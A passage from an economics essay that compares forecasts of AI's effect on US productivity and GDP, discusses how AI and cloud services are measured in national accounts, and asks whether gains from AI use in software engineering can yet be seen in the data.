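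*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of national accounting, explains that AI services don't appear directly in GDP when a firm uses them to make something else. GDP rises only if the firm or the workers it no longer needs produce more. (The study is separate from the similarly titled Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues.)

The accounts can therefore make it look as if the software industry uses most of the new capital. Bontadini and colleagues found that the share of income going to digital capital has risen sharply in the software industry and only modestly elsewhere. When they counted firms' cloud payments as part of those firms' capital income, the rise in other industries was noticeably larger. This shows that other industries use more digital capital than the accounts suggest. But the adjustment covers all cloud spending, including ordinary data storage,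 so it doesn't measure how much more AI they use.

Cloud prices are also hard to compare with the cost of owning equipment. Fleming found that the price of cloud computing fell by 1.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2021, while the yearly cost of owning computers fell by 3.4 percent. Neither figure includes the savings from moving to the cloud, which can be large because a company then pays only for the computing it uses. A shop that owns its computers needs enough of them for the busiest week of December.

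The price of AI itself is even less certain. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of processing a given amount of text fell by about 24 percent a year. When they adjusted for the models' scores on capability tests, it fell by about 38 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent. In *Our AI work*, Haskel (2026) compares these declines to those of computer hardware in the 1990s and 2000s.

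*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) implies a much faster decline. It estimates that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent. Dividing spending by output suggests that the cost of a unit of AI output fell by nearly 90 percent a year. The two studies define quality differently and cover different activities, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a national statistics office would measure the AI industry very differently depending on which approach it chose.

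### Output per developer

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, looked for AI's effect in national data by dividing price-adjusted US software output by the number of software developers. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year between 2003 and 2022 and 6 percent a year between 2022 and 2025.

If AI caused the whole acceleration, the average developer was producing about 6 percent more by 2025 than the earlier trend would predict. That is far less than most developers report, but it fits the studies of finished software, which suggested a gain of between zero and about 30 percent. The average includes developers who hardly used AI, and it covers only the first few months of widespread work with agents.

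The acceleration of about 2 points a year is less than half the error that Fleming found in official prices. A constant error would not affect the acceleration, because it would change growth equally before and after 2022. But if official prices have become less accurate since 2022, which is likely given the BLS and BEA methods, the true acceleration may be larger. The acceleration could also have other causes. Many technology companies cut staff after the pandemic, and they may have kept their most productive developers. Bessen calls the recent figures "only suggestive", which seems right for three years of data.

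## How a software-only estimate compares with economy-wide estimates and data

In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and arrived at 6.8 percent:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × saving per task × labor's share of costs

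This applies the rule of weight times gain to every kind of work at once. The saving per task is the gain, and the other three terms make up the weight. The MIT Stone Center lists both sets of inputs next to those used for three scenarios of the US economy in 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). That working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

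| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 27% | 40% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Labor in affected tasks, relative to GDP | 2.5% | 17% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
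| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The fifth row of the table is the product of the first, second and fourth. Korinek and colleagues' results are lower than the product of their inputs in the table because they use the logarithm of the gain and solve their model exactly. In the extreme scenario, their result is 13.4 percent, while direct multiplication would give 22 percent.

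Aghion and Bunel's forecast is about ten times Acemoglu's. The first two inputs account for a factor of 6.5, and the saving per task accounts for most of the rest.

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require, which put the exposed share at about 60 percent. Because that study measured a share of tasks, they had to assume that the share of GDP was similar.

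For the second input, both forecasts relied on computer vision research that found AI worth using for 23 percent of the relevant tasks at the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raised the share to 50 percent. A 50 percent annual decline would have raised it to about 80 percent. *Measuring the AI Economy* implies a decline of nearly 90 percent a year, which suggests that Aghion and Bunel may have been too cautious on this input.

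Estimates of the third input differ because of one experiment with programmers. Acemoglu averaged studies of writing and customer support and got 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8 percent, which raised the average to 40 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested too narrow a task. Without it, Aghion and Bunel's forecast would have been 4.6 percent instead of 6.8. The difference, 2.2 percent of GDP, is more than American employers pay all their software engineers. It is that large because the programmers' result also raised the assumed gain for accountants, managers and everyone else with exposed work.

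Both forecasts predate AI agents, and Acemoglu's now looks too low. It implies that AI will affect labor worth only 2.5 percent of GDP within ten years. Software engineers' pay is already 1 to 1.6 percent of GDP, and AI plays some part in most of their work. If all of that pay counts as affected, only 0.9 to 1.5 percent of GDP remains for all other occupations, including lawyers, analysts and customer support agents. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) fairly calls the estimate "deliberately conservative", but it is now hard to reconcile with how widely people use AI.

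### Putting the estimates on one basis

Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is the total increase in TFP over ten years, whereas Aghion and Bunel's headline figure of 0.68 is in percentage points of TFP growth per year. Korinek and colleagues emphasize GDP, which is 8.3 percent higher by 2030 in their substantial scenario. GDP rises much more than TFP in that scenario because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to add capital, and because automation requires buying machines to do work that people did before.

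Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. The table converts all these figures to percentage points of growth a year. Its estimate for software engineering alone assumes a 30 percent gain in finished software and a weight of 1 to 1.6 percent, which give a TFP gain of 0.3 to 0.4 percent over ten years.

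| Estimate | Period | TFP, points a year | GDP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering only | 10 years | 0.03–0.04 | – |
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.07 | – |
| Korinek, modest | 6 years | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Arnon | 10 years | – | 0.15 |
| Korinek, substantial | 6 years | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 0.68 | – |
| Korinek, extreme | 6 years | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The software figure is about half of Acemoglu's total but about a twentieth of Aghion and Bunel's. These totals differ too much for either comparison to show how important software engineering is to AI's overall effect. Published forecasts vary even more than the table shows. A list compiled by Cunningham (2025) runs from Acemoglu's 0.07 percent to 18 percent, the forecast for a scenario in which AI can do nearly all human work.

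Even specialists can mix up levels and growth rates. Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton estimate with forecasts of roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Arnon's 1.5 percent is a level that GDP reaches after ten years, which makes it about a tenth as large and closer to their modest scenario. (They cite a paper by Arnon and Smetters, which may contain a different estimate.)

Annual averages also don't show when the growth happens. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. Arnon expects the boost to growth to peak in the early 2030s and then fade, leaving GDP 3.7 percent higher by 2075. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but raised its growth rate only while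 people were installing bulbs. A single 30 percent gain for software engineers would work the same way. AI has to keep improving or speed up invention to have a lasting effect on growth.

Aghion and Bunel also used a method that needs no list of tasks, measuring how much labor productivity growth rose in earlier technological booms. Annual growth rose by 1.3 percentage points with electricity in Europe in the 1920s and by 0.8 points with computers in the United States from 1996 to 2007. These figures are useful for judging what is normal, but applying them to AI requires assuming that it will resemble electricity or computers, which is not yet known. The figure from Blumenfeld and colleagues can be compared with these estimates only after it is converted to the same measure and number of years.

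### What the software figure leaves out

The largest omission is probably AI's use in other jobs. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected tasks worth 14 percent of the economy's wages, but that workers used it for only about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Their starting gains of 35 to 57 percent per task imply a TFP effect of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far.

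This total includes software engineering, yet it is about the same as the software-only figure in the table. Engineers can't account for all of it, so one of the inputs must be wrong. The 30 percent gain may be too high for the average engineer. If the gain is 12 percent, the upper limit that Chen and Stratton found for finished tasks in firms, software contributes 0.1 to 0.2 percent and other workers account for the rest of the total. The starting point may also be too low, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses data from late 2025 and ignores tasks for which people rarely use AI.

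Applying experimental results to whole occupations is a risky way to fill this gap. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that whether people choose to use AI may depend on their skill and experience. Beginners can gain most in a trial that gives everyone the same tool, but in an ordinary office the experienced staff may be the ones who use it.

One can add gains in other work to the software figure if they come from different uses of AI. For example, the total should include the time an insurer's claims handlers save by drafting letters with a chatbot. But the software figure may already include the time they save because programmers used AI to build a better claims system.

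Adding separate estimates introduces little error when the gains are modest. Suppose software engineering has a weight of 2 percent, other office work has a weight of 20 percent, and AI makes both 30 percent more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gains calculated separately are 0.49 and 5.11 percent of GDP, or 5.60 percent in total. Calculating them together gives 5.64 percent. The combined gain is slightly larger because each kind of work is more useful when the other has also improved. Much larger gains would depend more on the work AI hasn't improved. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they limit growth even when other tasks improve very quickly.

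The value of faster research is harder to add to an estimate. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research and development, and their examples include protein research, work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of coding tools to speed up AI research. Getting a drug to patients two years earlier is worth far more than the hours its developers saved, and a software-only estimate misses that value. But Aghion and Bunel note that someone still has to test new ideas in the physical world. An AI system can propose millions of new materials much faster than laboratories can make them.

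Korinek and colleagues expect little from this channel by 2030. In their model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so a richer economy does more research. In the extreme scenario, the extra spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6 percent because discoveries accumulate slowly. They call this a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development.

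That kind of feedback is easy to count twice. Many people who do AI research write software for a living, so their pay is already in the weight for software engineering. If their work leads to better coding models, engineers everywhere get a larger productivity gain. This benefit can be added to an estimate that uses today's gain, but an estimate that uses a forecast of engineers' productivity in 2030 probably includes it already.

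Spending on data centers is easier to separate, at least during construction. One can add it to the software figure after subtracting imported chips and other imported equipment, which aren't part of US GDP. But its effect depends on continued construction, while the gain from better software production would remain afterward.

Adding the services that finished data centers sell to the value of the labor AI saves would count those services twice. Suppose AI saves a software company labor worth $30 million a year, and the company pays a data center $10 million for the computing. If the people it no longer needs produce equally valuable things elsewhere, GDP rises by at most $30 million, not $40 million, because the company pays the data center out of what it saves. If the data center's equipment and staff would otherwise have produced $10 million of something else, the gain is only $20 million.

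### Is it a lower bound?

The software figure omits many of AI's effects, but it is a lower bound on what AI will add to the economy only if it is accurate and net of AI's costs, and if AI's other effects do not reduce output on balance. Aghion and Bunel similarly write that their own forecast may be seen as a lower bound because it leaves out new ideas, but that it also leaves out barriers to growth, such as weak competition among AI suppliers.

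The costs of adopting AI are the clearest threat to its economic gains in the short run. If every American worker spent ten hours a year learning to use AI or reorganizing work around it, they would use about half a percent of their working time. With labor at 57 percent of GDP, the lost output would be almost 0.3 percent of GDP, about enough to cancel a 30 percent gain for software engineers if they have a weight of 1 percent.

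But much of this loss comes from how statisticians measure output. Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, gives an example in his analysis of US productivity for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. The accounts record an investment when a company's employees build an office, but only a wage expense when they redesign the company to use AI well, although the new design may be just as valuable. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies make many such investments, and too high later, when the results raise output but statisticians don't count them as capital. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. In earlier research, Syverson and two coauthors found that for other technologies the initial understatement could last more than a decade.

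Adoption costs therefore weaken the claim that measured GDP will rise by at least the software figure within a few years. They have much less effect on the claim that the economy will eventually be able to produce that much more. Some of the spending will be wasted, however, including staff time on AI projects that fail and are abandoned.

The basic rule assumes that displaced workers find other productive work. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.6 percent in 2030, compared with 3.8 percent without AI. If the extra 0.8 percent of workers would each have produced output equal to the average wage, and nothing replaced their work, GDP would be about 0.5 percent lower, which could cancel the whole gain from software engineering.

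In most cases, AI does the work that unemployed people used to do, so the economy keeps that output and loses at most the cost of the computing. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher even after allowing for the extra unemployment. Korinek and colleagues leave out the risk that unemployed people spend less and other businesses then lose sales.

The software figure itself may be too high if it counts sales that only move between firms. Suppose two food delivery companies each use AI to build twice as many features. If one attracts a million customers from the other, its sales rise and its engineers look more productive, but the total number of food orders may not increase. Demirer and colleagues found something like this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, where the number of new apps rose sharply but their total use did not. This competition has some value, because customers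 may prefer the better app, and it is less common in software that a hospital or factory writes for its own use. But an estimate based on the number of apps or releases could easily exceed the gain to the economy.

AI could also weaken competition. Aghion and Bunel argue that large technology companies first raised productivity growth and then slowed it by discouraging new firms from entering their markets. They worry that the same companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. If that control kept enough good firms out, the loss could exceed the gain from software engineering, though nobody has measured this loss for AI.

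The software figure is a reasonable lower bound on AI's long-run effect if it uses a cautious estimate of the gain in finished software and subtracts the cost of AI. The total would fall below a few tenths of a percent of GDP only if other uses of AI did considerable net harm, and the evidence for such harm is weak. The figure isn't a reliable lower bound on AI's effect on measured GDP over the next two or three years, because adoption costs and workers' time between jobs could outweigh the gain. An estimate based on commits or lines of code isn't a safe lower bound over any period.

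### What US data show so far

Syverson reports that US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than if productivity had kept growing at the 2010s rate. That would be a large change, but productivity grew even faster in the boom of 1995 to 2004, by nearly 3 percent a year.

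The acceleration began a few months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small. Syverson therefore doubts that AI was its only initial cause and points to the rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. AI may still have contributed later. In a Federal Reserve staff review, Carollo and colleagues also found only a small effect so far. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually.

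Carollo and colleagues also report that software prices have risen recently. They suggest that part of the rise may reflect new AI features, in which case customers are paying more for a better product. But software prices should fall relative to other prices if cheaper software is to make other industries more productive, and the recent figures show no sign yet that savings in software engineering have reached customers as lower prices.

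If AI caused the acceleration, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of its firms that had adopted AI. Sectors with more adoption did tend to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened the correlation most, because its productivity rose sharply although few retailers used AI. Excluding retail more than doubled the correlation.

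Syverson is rightly wary of dropping retail, since you can find a pattern in almost any small set of sectors by removing the one that doesn't fit. The later period also includes three years before ChatGPT, so the result could reflect other changes in the same industries. The sectors that adopted AI most are information, finance and professional services, which employ many software engineers, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether the gain came from engineers or from everyone else in those sectors.

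### Could anyone detect a gain of 0.5 percent?

A gain of 0.5 percent spread over three years adds about 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This is roughly a quarter of the acceleration that Syverson found, so software engineering could explain a noticeable part of it. But this is hard to confirm because productivity growth also changes a lot for other reasons.

As an illustration, suppose growth typically varies by 1 percentage point from year to year (its standard deviation), and each year is independent of the others. To look for an effect, one compares the average of the three years with the average of the ten years before. The standard error of the difference is:

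√(1²/3 + 1²/10) = 0.66 percentage points

The effect is a quarter of the standard error. A conventional test would show a significant change about 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if AI had no effect. The gain would have to be 1.3 points a year, or nearly 4 percent over three years, to be significant about half the time.

More years of data would hardly help. Even if AI kept adding 0.17 points every year, and economists knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without it, they would need almost 140 years of data for the average effect to reach the usual threshold for significance. In practice, detecting the effect would be even harder because growth also drifts over long periods. In Aghion and Bunel's US figures, average growth rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, then fell to 1 percent in 2008–2017. Both changes are several times larger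 than 0.17 points.

A gain of this size would be much easier to see in the software industry than in the whole economy. If the industry makes up 5 percent of GDP and the whole gain occurs there, a gain of 0.5 percent of GDP equals 10 percent of the industry's value added, or more than 3 points of extra productivity growth a year. Bessen's figures for output per developer show an acceleration of about 2 points a year since 2022. Despite the problems with software prices, these figures are therefore more informative about this channel than economy-wide productivity growth.
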